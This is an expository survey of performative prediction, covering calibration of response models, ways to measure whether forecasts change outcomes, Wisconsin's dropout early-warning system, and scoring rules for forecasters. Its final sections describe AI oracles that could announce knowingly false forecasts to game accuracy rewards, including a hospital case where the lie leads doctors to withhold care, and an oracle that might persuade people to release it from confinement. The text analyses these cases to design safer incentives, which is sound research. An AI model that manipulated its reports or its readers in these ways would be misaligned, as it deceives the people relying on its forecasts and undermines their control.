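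Suppose every pupil has a 0.5 chance of graduating, but a faulty program forecasts 0.8 for pupils with even ID numbers and 0.2 for the rest. Tests that use grades and age, but not ID numbers or the forecasts, don't detect the fault, because the average forecast is 0.5 in every group they can distinguish. A test that counts graduates with a forecast of 0.8 does detect it, because they make up 25% of real pupils and 40% of simulated ones.

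Kim and Perdomo place performative outcome indistinguishability at the no-access level. Its tests use a person's features, the decision a benchmark rule makes and the outcome, but not the model's probability for that outcome. The companion condition on the model's own rules is harder to place. Its tests don't use the probabilities directly, but they use decisions computed from them, which give some information about the probabilities. Kim and Perdomo think the higher levels could in principle be extended to the performative setting, but leave a full treatment to future work.

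### Multiaccuracy carries over

The last section of Kim and Perdomo's paper asks which forms of calibration work for a response model. Multiaccuracy does. They require, for every rule h in H and every decision ŷ,

|E[(p*(x, ŷ) − p̃(x, ŷ)) · 1{h(x) = ŷ}]| ≤ ε.

The model's predictions for decision ŷ must be right on average among the people to whom h would give that decision. The flat model of the referendum, which predicts 0.5 for everyone, fails this condition. Under the rule that sends each age group the matching leaflet, half the voters get the fees leaflet, and 80% of them support the measure. The error, weighted by their share of voters, is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.15. The pensions leaflet adds another 0.15, which gives the gap of 0.3 between the modelled and the real loss.

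This condition covers all bounded losses that are input-oblivious, meaning they depend on the decision and the outcome but not on who the person is. A district that counts dropouts and the cost of tutoring has such a loss. For these losses, the gap between a rule's real and modelled loss is the sum, over decisions ŷ, of the error above multiplied by ℓ(ŷ, 1) − ℓ(ŷ, 0). If losses lie between 0 and 1, that factor lies between −1 and 1, so the gap is at most kε for k decisions.

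The paper gives 2ε for any number of decisions, which is correct for two but not for more. Suppose a rule assigns a third of pupils each to tutoring, mentoring and no help, and the model overstates the graduation rate under each by 0.03. Weighted by its share of pupils, each error is 0.01, so the model passes at ε = 0.01. But it overstates the rule's overall graduation rate by 0.03, which is more than 2ε. The mistake is easy to fix by using a smaller tolerance for each decision.

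The practical gain from multiaccuracy is that auditing can take fewer runs of the learner. To check the benchmark rules, POI-Boost runs its learner twice per loss in each round, whereas multiaccuracy needs two runs per decision. With two decisions and a thousand losses, multiaccuracy takes 4 runs per round instead of 2,000. Kim and Perdomo omit the formal statement because it follows the pattern of the earlier reduction.

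The guarantee doesn't cover a loss that counts only dropouts from one neighborhood, because that loss isn't input-oblivious. A developer could extend the guarantee to it by adding tests restricted to pupils from that neighborhood. Gopalan and colleagues protect subgroups in ordinary prediction in much the same way, by multicalibrating over products of a subgroup and a benchmark rule.

### Full calibration doesn't carry over cheaply

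A user of a response model bases her action on k predictions instead of one. One might hope to calibrate the predictions for each decision separately, but that isn't enough. Suppose two schools of equal size have these graduation rates, and the model is exactly right about untutored pupils:

| School | Untutored, model and truth | Tutored, model | Tutored, truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
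| South | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The model predicts 0.6 for every tutored pupil, and if the district tutored everyone, 60% would graduate. So both sets of predictions are perfectly calibrated. But a district with free tutors will tutor only at North, where it expects tutoring to raise the graduation rate, but tutoring lowers it. The district expects 70% of all its pupils to graduate and gets 55%, when tutoring everyone or nobody would have given 60%.

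Calibrating the pair of predictions would reveal the error, because the pairs (0.4, 0.6) and (0.8, 0.6) fall into different cells. However, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of decisions. If the model rounds its predictions to multiples of 0.1, there are 11 cells for one decision, 121 for two and about 26 billion for ten, which is more than the number of people any trial could enroll.

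Kim and Perdomo present this growth as a problem with the direct translation of multicalibration, but they don't prove that every form of full calibration must involve such growth.

### Decision calibration for response models

*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* addresses a similar explosion that occurs when there are many possible outcomes. Kim and Perdomo adapt its approach to problems with many possible decisions. For each input-oblivious loss, a user would compute a decision rule from the model. Among the people to whom this rule gives decision ŷ, the model's predictions of the outcome under ŷ must be right on average, with the error weighted by these people's share of the population as before. At North and South, the rule tutors half of all pupils. For them, the model predicts 0.6 and the truth is 0.3. The weighted error is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.15, so the model fails.

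They prove that this condition implies performative decision outcome indistinguishability for all bounded input-oblivious losses. A model that satisfies both this condition and multiaccuracy is therefore a performative omnipredictor for all such losses. The paper states a tolerance of 4ε, which again holds for two decisions and becomes 2kε for k decisions.

With two decisions, we can plot each pupil as a point in a square, with the untutored prediction along one side and the tutored prediction along the other. Each loss divides the square with a straight line, and the user tutors the pupils on one side of it. Full calibration adds up the sizes of the errors in all 121 cells. Decision calibration lets errors in different cells cancel, as long as the total error on each side of every line is within ε of zero.

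The hard part is finding a loss that fails. An input-oblivious loss is a set of 2k numbers, one for each combination of decision and outcome. Kim and Perdomo's simple method tries every combination of these numbers on a fine grid. With steps of 0.1 between −1 and 1, there are about 194,000 losses for two decisions and 17 trillion for five. The number of people needed grows far more slowly, so computation becomes the limit before data does.

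Once the search finds a failing loss, the model only has to store that loss's 2k numbers and the decision concerned, and then apply POI-Boost's usual correction. There is therefore a performative omnipredictor for all bounded input-oblivious losses whose size depends on the complexity of the benchmark rules, the number of decisions and the tolerance, but no longer on the complexity of the losses. The proof doesn't show how to find this model quickly when there are many decisions.

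Kim and Perdomo leave open whether a faster search exists, and suggest that techniques from *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* may help. They also leave open whether a developer could train a response model without considering losses at all, as Gopalan and colleagues do for ordinary forecasts. Their slow search is already practical in the common case where the choice is between one treatment and none.

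### Regret for users downstream

Work from 2025 on ordinary prediction takes the same idea further. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, by Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, replaces full calibration with the relaxed proper calibration described earlier. *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses*, by Lu, Roth and Shi, aims for a stronger guarantee to users, low swap regret. A user has low swap regret if, for each action, no benchmark rule would have done much better on the occasions when she took that action.

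*Collaborative Prediction* (2025) describes a sufficient condition for this, called decision cross-calibration. The forecasts must be right on average for each combination of the action the user takes and the action a benchmark rule would have taken.

Outcome performativity undermines this kind of looking back. Ann can work out how wet she would have got without her umbrella, because carrying it didn't affect whether it rained. A district can't work out how its tutored pupils would have done without tutoring, because the tutoring may have changed their results.

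The condition still makes sense for a response model. Some pupils would be tutored under the model's rule but not under a benchmark rule. If the model's predictions for this group are right on average both with and without tutoring, switching the group to the benchmark can't help, because the model rates tutoring at least as highly as no tutoring for each pupil. This condition is stricter than Kim and Perdomo's pair of conditions, which check the two options on different, larger groups. It also requires data on both options for every such group.

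## Measuring the effect of forecasts without a full trial

Most organizations that publish forecasts have years of records but have never run a randomised trial. A school district might know each pupil's features x, the forecast ŷ it published and whether the pupil graduated. But it usually can't learn p*(x, ŷ) from these records, because its software gives the same forecast to every pupil with the same features.

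Suppose pupils with a C average always get a forecast of 0.6, and 70% of them graduate. As with the two hospitals that had identical records, we can't tell from the data whether the forecast affected the graduation rate, and more records of the same kind wouldn't help.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that this obstacle is general. They allow the outcome to be any number, so p* here is the expected outcome. If the forecast is a fixed function f(x), a model that ignores its second input and always returns p*(x, f(x)) fits the records as well as p* does. The two models differ only on combinations of x and forecast that never occur in the records. Statisticians call this a lack of overlap. A similar problem arises in a regression on two perfectly correlated variables.

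The district could leave the forecast out and predict graduation from features alone, but that model goes wrong as soon as the forecasts change. Suppose each point added to a forecast adds α points to the expected outcome. Replacing the forecaster f_old with f_new then raises the model's expected squared error by

α² · E[(f_new(x) − f_old(x))²].

If α is 0.5 and every pupil's forecast moves by 0.2, the model is off by 0.1 for every pupil, and its squared error rises by 0.01.

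### When records are enough

The effect can be measured from the records if the old forecasts contained some randomness. If a program adds random noise to its forecasts, some C pupils get 0.5 and others get 0.7, and comparing their outcomes shows the effect of the different forecasts, much as a trial would. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that such records can be used to draw conclusions about any new forecaster, as long as the old one had some chance of giving each kind of pupil the forecasts the new one would give. Noise added for differential privacy, a technique for protecting personal data, would work.

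Laplace noise, the standard choice for this purpose, can in principle produce any forecast, but large deviations are rare. With a scale of 0.05, a forecast differs from its usual value by 0.3 or more about one time in 400, so the records would contain few such cases. Some organizations can't add noise at all. A lender that randomized its credit scores would also randomize its interest rates, which regulators don't permit.

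Other sources of randomness can also help measure a forecast's effect. In a longer version of their paper, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that if a forecast affects people only through a decision such as tutoring, random variation in that decision is enough, provided someone records the decision. Luck on a test can be used too, because it gives equally able pupils different forecasts, but the analyst has to know how noisy the test is.

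An analyst can still measure the effect of a deterministic forecast if the forecasting program is more complicated than the process it forecasts, a condition called overparameterization. Suppose the outcome is 0.3x + 0.5ŷ, where x is a test score and ŷ is the forecast. If the program forecasts x², the outcomes follow 0.3x + 0.5x². An analyst who knows that the test score's own effect is linear can attribute the x² term to the forecast, so the forecast's effect is 0.5. If the program forecast x instead, the outcomes would follow 0.8x, and the analyst couldn't tell how much of the 0.8 came from the forecast.

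This analysis depends on knowing that the score's effect is linear. Suppose the true outcome is x² and the program forecasts x² without influencing anyone. The same analysis would then attribute the entire outcome to the forecast. This mistake is easy to make because developers build complicated programs to follow the curves in the real relationship. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues answer that modern models often have far more capacity than they need, and that features and forecasts have no particular reason to affect outcomes in the same way. This may be true, but it can't be confirmed from the records.

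The last condition applies to systems that publish a category, such as "high risk", instead of a probability. Two pupils with nearly identical scores can then get different labels. If the graduation rate otherwise changes smoothly with the score, a jump in the rate at the cut-off must come from the label. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. For example, if 80% of pupils who just receive the high-risk label graduate, against 76% of those who just miss it, the label raises the graduation rate by four percentage points for pupils near the cut-off.

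To extend that estimate to everyone, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that the outcome is a sum of two parts, one depending on the features and the other on the label. This implies that the label helps strong and weak pupils equally. For graduation this can't be exactly true, since a pupil with a 99% chance can't gain four percentage points. Without the assumption, the estimate holds only near the cut-off, and it fails even there if something else changes at the same score, such as eligibility for a grant.

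### Experiments on simulated effects

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested all three conditions on partly simulated data. They took people's features from a US Census income dataset, fitted a forecaster to the real incomes, and simulated an effect of the forecast with strength α between 0 and 1 to generate 200,000 training records. They tested the trained models under a very different forecaster, fitted to randomly shuffled incomes. They repeated each experiment ten times.

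When the forecaster was deterministic and linear, a model that took the forecast ŷ as an input did worse than one that ignored it. The first model attributed the whole outcome to the forecast and predicted (1 + α)ŷ. The old forecast nearly equals the part of the outcome that comes from the features, so under a new forecaster the expected outcome is about f_old(x) + αf_new(x). The first model predicts (1 + α)f_new(x), so its error is about f_new(x) − f_old(x). A model fitted to features alone predicts (1 + α)f_old(x), and its error is α times as large. At α = 0.5, including the forecast doubles the error.

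The result reversed when the forecaster added even a small amount of noise, used squared features or rounded its forecasts to discrete values. In each case, the model that included the forecast did as well as a baseline trained on data from the new forecaster. In a version with neural networks, the direct effect of the features came from a network with three hidden units, and including the forecast helped once the forecaster had more than three.

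In runs with up to 25,000 records, moderate samples were enough to produce these gains, so 200,000 records weren't needed. With 5,000 records, however, errors became larger and more variable the further the new forecaster was from the old one. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore advise changing a forecaster in small steps and collecting new data after each.

The experiments show that ordinary machine learning can exploit the conditions when they hold. But the experimenters built the conditions into the data, so the results don't show how often real systems satisfy them. Methods of this kind also require stored forecasts, which public benchmark datasets rarely include.

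### Testing for any effect at all

A district that only wants to know whether its forecasts affect outcomes can run a small experiment before it builds a forecaster. *Actions Have Consequences*, by Gower-Winter and Krempl, proposes this method and names it Outcome Performativity A/B Detection (OPAB). The experimenter assigns each person a prediction of 0 or 1 by coin toss, waits for the outcomes, and compares the counts in the two groups with a standard test, usually the chi-squared test. A p-value of 0.05 or less counts as detecting an effect.

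The coin toss matters because pupils whom an existing forecaster expects to graduate would graduate more often than the others even if nobody saw the forecasts.

The number of people needed depends on how far apart the two groups' outcomes are. Let a₀ and a₁ be the probabilities of the outcome after predictions of 0 and 1, and let s = a₀ + a₁. The estimated number of people per group is

N = 3.841 · (2s − s²) / (2(a₀ − a₁)²),

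where 3.841 is the chi-squared threshold for p = 0.05. For rates of 0.6 and 0.8, N is about 41. For rates of 0.70 and 0.75, it is about 613.

With these sample sizes, the average result only just reaches the threshold, so the test misses a real effect about half the time. Detecting the effect 80% of the time, the usual standard, takes about twice as many people, or 83 and 1,250 per group.

Gower-Winter and Krempl derive a bound for each of three models of how predictions affect outcomes. In the simplest, the outcome depends only on the prediction, and a₀ and a₁ are the probabilities of outcome 1 after each prediction. In the model-based version, each prediction shifts a person's features by a fixed amount, and a linear classifier determines the outcome from the shifted features. Here a₀ and a₁ are the shares of people with outcome 1 after each prediction.

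In the misclassification version, only a prediction that differs from a person's desired outcome has any effect. That outcome, otherwise certain, then happens with probability γ₀ or γ₁, depending on whether it is 0 or 1. With p₀ as the share of people whose desired outcome is 0,

a₀ = γ₁(1 − p₀) and a₁ = 1 − γ₀p₀.

The printed bound for this case looks different, but substituting these two rates into the formula above gives the same result. If half the people have each desired outcome and γ₀ = γ₁ = 0.9, the rates are 0.45 and 0.55, and N is about 192. In this model, the effects of wrong predictions are always in the same direction, so they can't cancel. Detection therefore fails only when the effects are weak or the sample is small.

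With a fixed number of people, some effects are too small to detect, and Gower-Winter and Krempl call these cases regions of indistinguishability. For rates near 0.5, the formula gives a minimum detectable gap of 44 percentage points with 10 people per group, 14 points with 100, 4.4 with 1,000 and 1.4 with 10,000. In their simulations with the same four group sizes, the undetectable region shrinks in this way.

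Gower-Winter and Krempl also simulated effects on six public datasets, using a tenth of each. In a census dataset of about 32,000 people, which left some 1,600 per group, OPAB reliably found effects over a wide range of strengths. In a breast cancer dataset of 569 people, which left fewer than 30 per group, it missed many. With a tenth of the data, OPAB detected effects more consistently than an earlier method that checks whether a model's true positive rate changes after deployment, although they had to rebuild that method from its written description.

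Their only test on real outcomes uses records from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion site that placed recommended items on its page at random. They treat an item's position, left or right, as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position had a statistically significant effect on clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The men's effect was tiny, and the test detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000. A position on a page isn't a forecast, so the result shows that the test can work on real records, but it doesn't show that forecasts commonly change outcomes.

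OPAB's main weakness is that it compares only overall averages. It would find no effect in the referendum example, where each leaflet produces 50% support overall but switching leaflets changes each voter's probability of support by 60 points. OPAB can therefore provide evidence of an effect but not of its absence. The experiment also requires people to take the random predictions seriously, and counsellors who learn that a forecast came from a coin toss will probably ignore it.

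### Wisconsin's early-warning system

Researchers could estimate the effect of Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) without a trial because it used a published cut-off. Each year DEWS estimated the chance that each middle-school pupil would finish high school on time, using more than 40 features such as test scores, attendance and family income. Schools could log on to see each pupil's score and a label of low, moderate or high risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) covers about 215,000 eighth-graders whose graduation outcomes could be observed.

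The system ranked pupils well. Nearly 97% of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk. The AUC was 0.80, somewhat below the 0.86 predicted in earlier work on the system.

The scores were poorly calibrated and consistently understated pupils' chances of graduating. White pupils who scored around 0.35 and non-White pupils who scored around 0.6 both graduated at a rate of 80%. A school that helped the lowest scorers first would therefore reach White pupils before equally at-risk non-White pupils. Multicalibration over race would have prevented this. Forecasts can also turn out too low because they prompt help that works, but the effects estimated below are only a few percentage points, far too small to explain the 45-point gap between White pupils' scores and their graduation rate.

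Perdomo and colleagues estimated the effect of the labels with a regression discontinuity design. The software put a margin of about 0.03 on either side of each score and labelled the pupil high risk if the whole range lay below 0.785, low risk if it all lay above, and moderate risk otherwise. The researchers compared pupils just on either side of each boundary between labels, in districts that logged on at least once a year. They found no sign that anyone had manipulated scores near the boundaries, and pupils on the two sides had similar attendance and backgrounds.

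| Change of label | Distance from boundary | Effect on graduation (points) | 95% interval | Pupils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 0.01 | +4.8 | −2.0 to 11.6 | 1,888 |
| Moderate to high risk | 0.005 | +5.7 | −4.0 to 15.5 | 952 |
| Moderate to high risk | 0.02 | +2.4 | −2.5 to 7.3 | 3,461 |
| Low to moderate risk | 0.01 | +2.2 | −2.7 to 7.1 | 2,746 |

The first row gives the main estimate. A five-point effect would be worth having, since about five points separate a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation from one at the 85th. But every interval includes zero, and Perdomo and colleagues conclude that they can't rule out that there is no effect. They regard the results as insensitive to the distance from the boundary, although doubling that distance halves the estimate.

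The study was also too small to settle the question. If the true effect were 4.8 points, a study this imprecise would find a significant result only a little over a quarter of the time. Assigning the two labels to the same 1,888 pupils by coin toss would have roughly halved the margin of error, because a discontinuity design requires also estimating how graduation changes with the score on each side of the cutoff.

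The design also does not measure every effect the system might have had. It compares the effects of different labels on pupils near the boundaries, so it would miss the benefit of extra attention if a counsellor gave the same amount to moderate-risk and high-risk pupils.

Perdomo and colleagues therefore also tried Mendler-Dünner's approach and trained two models to predict graduation, one with the DEWS score and label among its inputs (AUC 0.863) and one without (AUC 0.862). They relied on small differences between each year's software for randomness, but doubt that these were random enough. Even with enough randomness, the test was unlikely to detect an effect. If the high-risk label raised graduation by 4.8 percentage points for the 11% of pupils who received it, knowing the label would lower the squared error by at most about 0.0002, too little to show in a reported error of 0.052.

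### An accurate forecast with little effect

DEWS ranks people accurately, but there is no clear evidence that its forecasts change their outcomes. If the labels have no effect, the reaction function g is flat, meaning that publishing a forecast doesn't change the true probability. Ordinary calibration is then enough to make the forecast self-consistent. A response model would predict the same probability under all three labels, so it couldn't help anyone choose between them.

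One possible reason for a weak effect is that predicting a pupil's performance doesn't improve it unless an action follows, such as tutoring. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) makes this point in general terms. Wisconsin recommended that schools attend to high-risk pupils first but didn't require it. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and never systematically recorded what they did.

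Individual scores may also have added little to what schools already knew. Perdomo and colleagues trained one model on all features and another only on features of schools and districts. Of the 11% of pupils rated most at risk, 61% graduated in the first model's group and 68% in the second's. They argue that a programme that raises graduation by five percentage points would do so for either group, so the state could target schools instead of individual pupils. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this approach is also "much more actionable". Their argument depends on help working equally well for both groups, which can't be tested with the DEWS records.

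Randomised trials of similar systems haven't found large effects either, though they were short. Perdomo and colleagues describe one in 73 schools with about 38,000 pupils in three Midwestern states. After a year, the schools with an early-warning system had slightly less chronic absence but no measurable change in suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

In October 2023 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores from its website while it considered other tools. In August 2026 the department's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* page still listed the system's future as under evaluation. The state's on-time graduation rate reached a record 92% in 2024–25, according to the department's *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal*. Without a comparison group, that figure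 can't show whether or how withdrawing the scores affected graduation.

### What each kind of data can support

Detecting an effect, estimating its size and training a response model require progressively better data.

| Data | Detect an effect | Estimate its size | Train a response model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features and outcomes only | No | No | No |
| The same, plus deterministic forecasts | Only with assumptions about how features act | Only with the same assumptions | Only with the same assumptions |
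| Labels with a cut-off | Yes, near the cut-off | Near the cut-off | Only if a label has the same effect on everyone |
| Forecasts with random noise | Yes | For forecasts the noise often produces | For those forecasts only |
| Coin-toss predictions, outcomes counted by group | Yes, unless effects cancel | On average | No |
| Randomised trial with features recorded | Yes | Yes | Yes, if large enough |

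The number of people needed rises just as steeply. If tutoring raises graduation from 60% to 80%, a randomised comparison of about 170 pupils has an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Estimating the effect to within five points takes about 1,230 pupils, and training a response model with POI-Boost can take millions.

Even with more pupils, Wisconsin's data could not have supported a model of how graduation responds to tutoring, because the state recorded pupils' labels but not who received tutoring. At most, the data could support a model of how graduation responds to a label, and only for pupils close to a boundary.

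## Conditional questions and scoring rules for forecasters

K29 and similar algorithms correct their past errors and don't try to anticipate how people will react to a forecast. A well-informed expert can anticipate the reaction, and perhaps a capable AI system used only to answer questions (an "oracle" in the AI safety literature) could too. If such a forecaster is rewarded for accuracy, it can often do best by announcing a number it knows to be wrong.

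The usual way to pay for honest forecasts is with a proper scoring rule, which sets a payment based on the forecast and the outcome. A rule is proper if a forecaster who believes the probability is q maximizes their expected payment by announcing q, and strictly proper if every other announcement has a lower expected payment. Squared error, counted as a penalty, and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. These definitions assume that q doesn't depend on the announcement, but publishing a forecast can change q.

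### When accuracy rewards a false forecast

Take an event with the reaction function g(p) = 0.5 + 0.2p. The self-consistent forecast is 0.625. The expected squared error of announcing p is

g(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − g(p))p² = 0.5 − 0.8p + 0.6p²,

which is lowest at p = 2/3, or about 0.667. The true probability is then 0.633, so the best-scoring forecast is about three points too high. Its expected error is 0.2333, against 0.2344 for the honest forecast.

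Exaggerating pays because the expected squared error has two parts, (p − g(p))² for inaccuracy and g(p)(1 − g(p)) for the unpredictability of the event. Moving from 0.625 to 0.667 adds 0.0011 to the first part and takes 0.0022 off the second. Setting the derivative of the error to zero gives the size of the exaggeration:

p − g(p) = g′(p) · (p − ½).

The right-hand side is zero only if people don't react to small changes in the forecast, or if the forecast is exactly one half. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove a general version of this result for smooth scoring rules. If the reaction function is drawn at random from a sufficiently varied family of smooth functions, then with probability 1 no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both self-consistent and best-scoring.

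The gain in this example is tiny, but it can be larger in others. For the concert with g(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, the expected squared error is 0.2 + 0.1p, which is lowest at p = 0. A forecaster paid for accuracy would therefore announce that the concert can't sell out, instead of giving the honest forecast of 0.4, and the concert would then sell out one time in five.

Under squared error, a self-consistent forecast p has an expected error of p(1 − p), so even a forecaster restricted to self-consistent forecasts prefers those near 0 or 1. More generally, Oesterheld and colleagues show that under every strictly proper rule, a self-consistent forecast lying between others never scores best. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI system forecasts a bank run, and forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all self-consistent. The expected squared error is 0.09 for both 0.1 and 0.9, so the score doesn't distinguish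 a fairly safe bank from one that will probably fail. Without the restriction to self-consistent forecasts, the best announcement under their reaction function is 1. The bank then suffers a run with probability 0.946, and the expected squared error is 0.054.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that strictly proper rules do not deter manipulation. His model allows for audits, and he constructs a simple class of scoring rules that does deter it.

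### How wrong the best-scoring forecast can be

For yes-or-no events, the formula for the exaggeration also gives an upper bound on it. If L is the steepest slope of g, the forecast p that scores best under squared error differs from the true probability by at most L · |p − ½|, which is at most L/2. If L is below 1, there is only one self-consistent forecast, and p is within L/(1 − L) · |p − ½| of it. In the example with slope 0.2, the best-scoring forecast is 0.667, the true probability is 0.633, and the self-consistent forecast is 0.625. The distances from the best-scoring forecast to the other two equal the bounds, 0.033 and 0.042.

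Oesterheld and colleagues checked the bounds on simulated linear reaction functions. With two outcomes, the worst cases reached the bounds for slopes up to 0.5, and at 0.5 the forecast can be 25 percentage points off. They then drew 1,000 random linear reactions with five outcomes and solved 948 within the time limit. The average Euclidean distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true distribution was 0.10, and in a quarter of cases it was above 0.138. The bounds based on slope alone were loose here. They did not choose these functions to resemble real publics, so the results show only that sizeable errors don't require an unusual example.

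A different scoring rule can shrink the error when there are two outcomes. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecaster when the true probability is p. The exaggeration then becomes

p − g(p) = g′(p) · G′(p)/G″(p).

Under squared error, G′/G″ is p − ½. If the designer instead picks a rule with G′(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio is 1/K everywhere and the error is at most L/K, so the designer can make the error arbitrarily small by choosing a large enough K.

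Hardly anyone could use this rule to pay forecasters, because the penalty for a small misreport is proportional to e^(Kq), where q is the true probability. Suppose the slope can be as high as 0.5 and the error must stay below one percentage point. Then K is 50, and a small misreport is penalized about 4,000 times as heavily when q is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. Halving the permitted error raises that factor to about 17 million. A human expert would earn far more for care in one range than in another, and an AI system trained on the rule might learn to forecast well only where the stakes are high. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every proper rule with such a guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially. The rule also favors the highest of several self-consistent forecasts, which for the newspaper's bank is 0.9, while its mirror image favors the lowest.

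With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. The proof uses contour lines of G, along which honest forecasters all get the same expected score. For any proper rule, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a reaction in which moving the report along such a line shifts the true probabilities towards ones with higher expected scores, and the gain outweighs the penalty for misreporting.

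Another approach is to change what the forecaster optimizes. If a developer fits each new forecast to the outcomes that followed the previous one and treats those outcomes as fixed, the process leads to a self-consistent forecast under suitable conditions. The starting point determines which one, so the score no longer favors extremes. Ordinary training on past data works this way, but *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists ways in which an AI system could still come to exploit its influence on outcomes. It might search over possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Developers or markets might keep the systems with the best records, which favors those that make the world easier to predict. Or a system trained on historical data might generalize badly to cases where its forecasts affect outcomes.

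### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, remove the incentive for influence by rewarding an oracle only when nobody sees its answer. As a worst case, they assume the oracle is extremely capable and could write an answer that persuades people to release it from confinement.

Their counterfactual oracle answers a question about some quantity F, such as a company's profit. With a small probability, an erasure event E occurs. The answer o then goes only to an automatic system, which waits for the true value of F and pays the oracle according to a proper scoring rule S. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets nothing and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

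R = 1{E} · S(F, o).

The oracle is rewarded only when its answer is erased before anyone reads it, so a rewarded answer can't affect F. Its best answer is therefore the expected value of F given that the answer is erased. It gets no reward for an answer that persuades someone to release it, because that answer has been read.

For the concert, the counterfactual oracle would answer 0.2. In Grunberg and Modigliani's terms, this is the correct private forecast, and it becomes wrong once published.

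Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment shows the same thing. They trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, using only erased cases, in which nobody read the forecast. In those cases, the companies made profits of 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If people did read the forecast, the profit was 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on erased cases but not on published ones. For a company that would have earned 6 with no published forecast, the network forecasts 6 and the company earns 7.8. The self-consistent forecast would have been 10.5.

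The design trades accuracy after publication for safety, and whether that is a good trade depends on the question. A school district might want to know which pupils will drop out if it does nothing special, and a forecast for the unread case comes close to answering that. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) similarly argues that when we ask an oracle to identify future dangers, we want predictions that defeat themselves. But the district can't learn from a forecast for the unread case whether tutoring would help.

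The automatic system that scores the answers also has to be immune to manipulation, and the question has to be precise enough for it to score. Asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if doctors give the treatment after an erasure. People also can't respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle, because the first would then predict a world in which they read the second one's answer. Only erased answers provide training data, so if one answer in a hundred is erased, collecting a thousand examples takes a hundred thousand questions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model that the oracle uses for planning.

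Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe an oracle that can choose its answers only from a short list of safe ones, and whose answers people always read. The list limits how the oracle can influence its readers, though it can still make a listed possibility come true by giving it as the answer. They recommend this oracle for questions where publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is best.

### Asking about each action

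A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome under each possible action. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, use Covid-19 to show why conditional forecasts can help. Suppose a large outbreak is certain without social distancing and impossible with it, and policymakers impose distancing only if the forecast probability of a large outbreak is above one half. A forecast above one half then leads to no large outbreak, while a forecast of one half or less leads to one, so every overall forecast is off by at least half. A lottery at the cut-off, like the school's, would make the forecast right on average, but it would leave the country unprotected half the time.

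Suppose the forecaster puts the probability of many cases at 1 without distancing and 0 with it. Policymakers choose the action with the lower forecast, so they impose distancing and see few cases. Both forecasts are correct, although the forecast for no distancing is never tested.

This works because the forecast affects the outbreak only through the policymakers' decision. Boeken and colleagues call the target forecast-invariant if the probability of the outcome given the action doesn't depend on the announced forecast. They prove that, if we know only the causal diagram, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the diagram rules out any route from forecast to outcome that bypasses the action.

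Forecast-invariance is a demanding condition, and Boeken and colleagues admit that it may be hard to justify in practice. If people read that an outbreak is certain without distancing and voluntarily stay at home, the forecast has changed the outcome under "no distancing" and is no longer right. The forecaster could also condition on people's behavior, but would then have more numbers to estimate.

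Vaguely described actions cause the same problem. In Hudson's example, a diner asks how much she would enjoy each nearby restaurant without specifying the dish. A forecaster who predicts that she won't enjoy the meal can nudge her towards ordering something cheap, which makes the forecast come true. Describing actions in more detail fixes this but makes the list of actions longer.

### Why conditional forecasts still invite lies

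Hudson's hospital example shows that a forecaster can manipulate conditional forecasts too. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. For one kind of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No single forecast is self-consistent, and the one with the lowest squared error is exactly 70%, so these patients don't get the extra care.

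If the unit asks for the risk of death both without and with the care, the honest answers are 0.9 and 0.2. The doctors then provide the care, and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. But if the forecaster says 0.9 and 0.95, the care appears harmful, so the doctors withhold it. Then 90% of the patients die as forecast, the expected squared error is only 0.09, and nobody tests the false 0.95. The idea goes back to Othman and Sandholm (2010), who proved that no scoring rule for a single forecaster can prevent such misreporting if the decision maker always takes the best-looking option and the rule treats all outcomes alike.

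Boeken and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of correctness. A conditional forecast is observationally correct if it is right for every action that has some chance of happening, and counterfactually correct if it is right for the rest. The answers 0.9 and 0.95 are observationally correct, but the patients die because of the counterfactual error.

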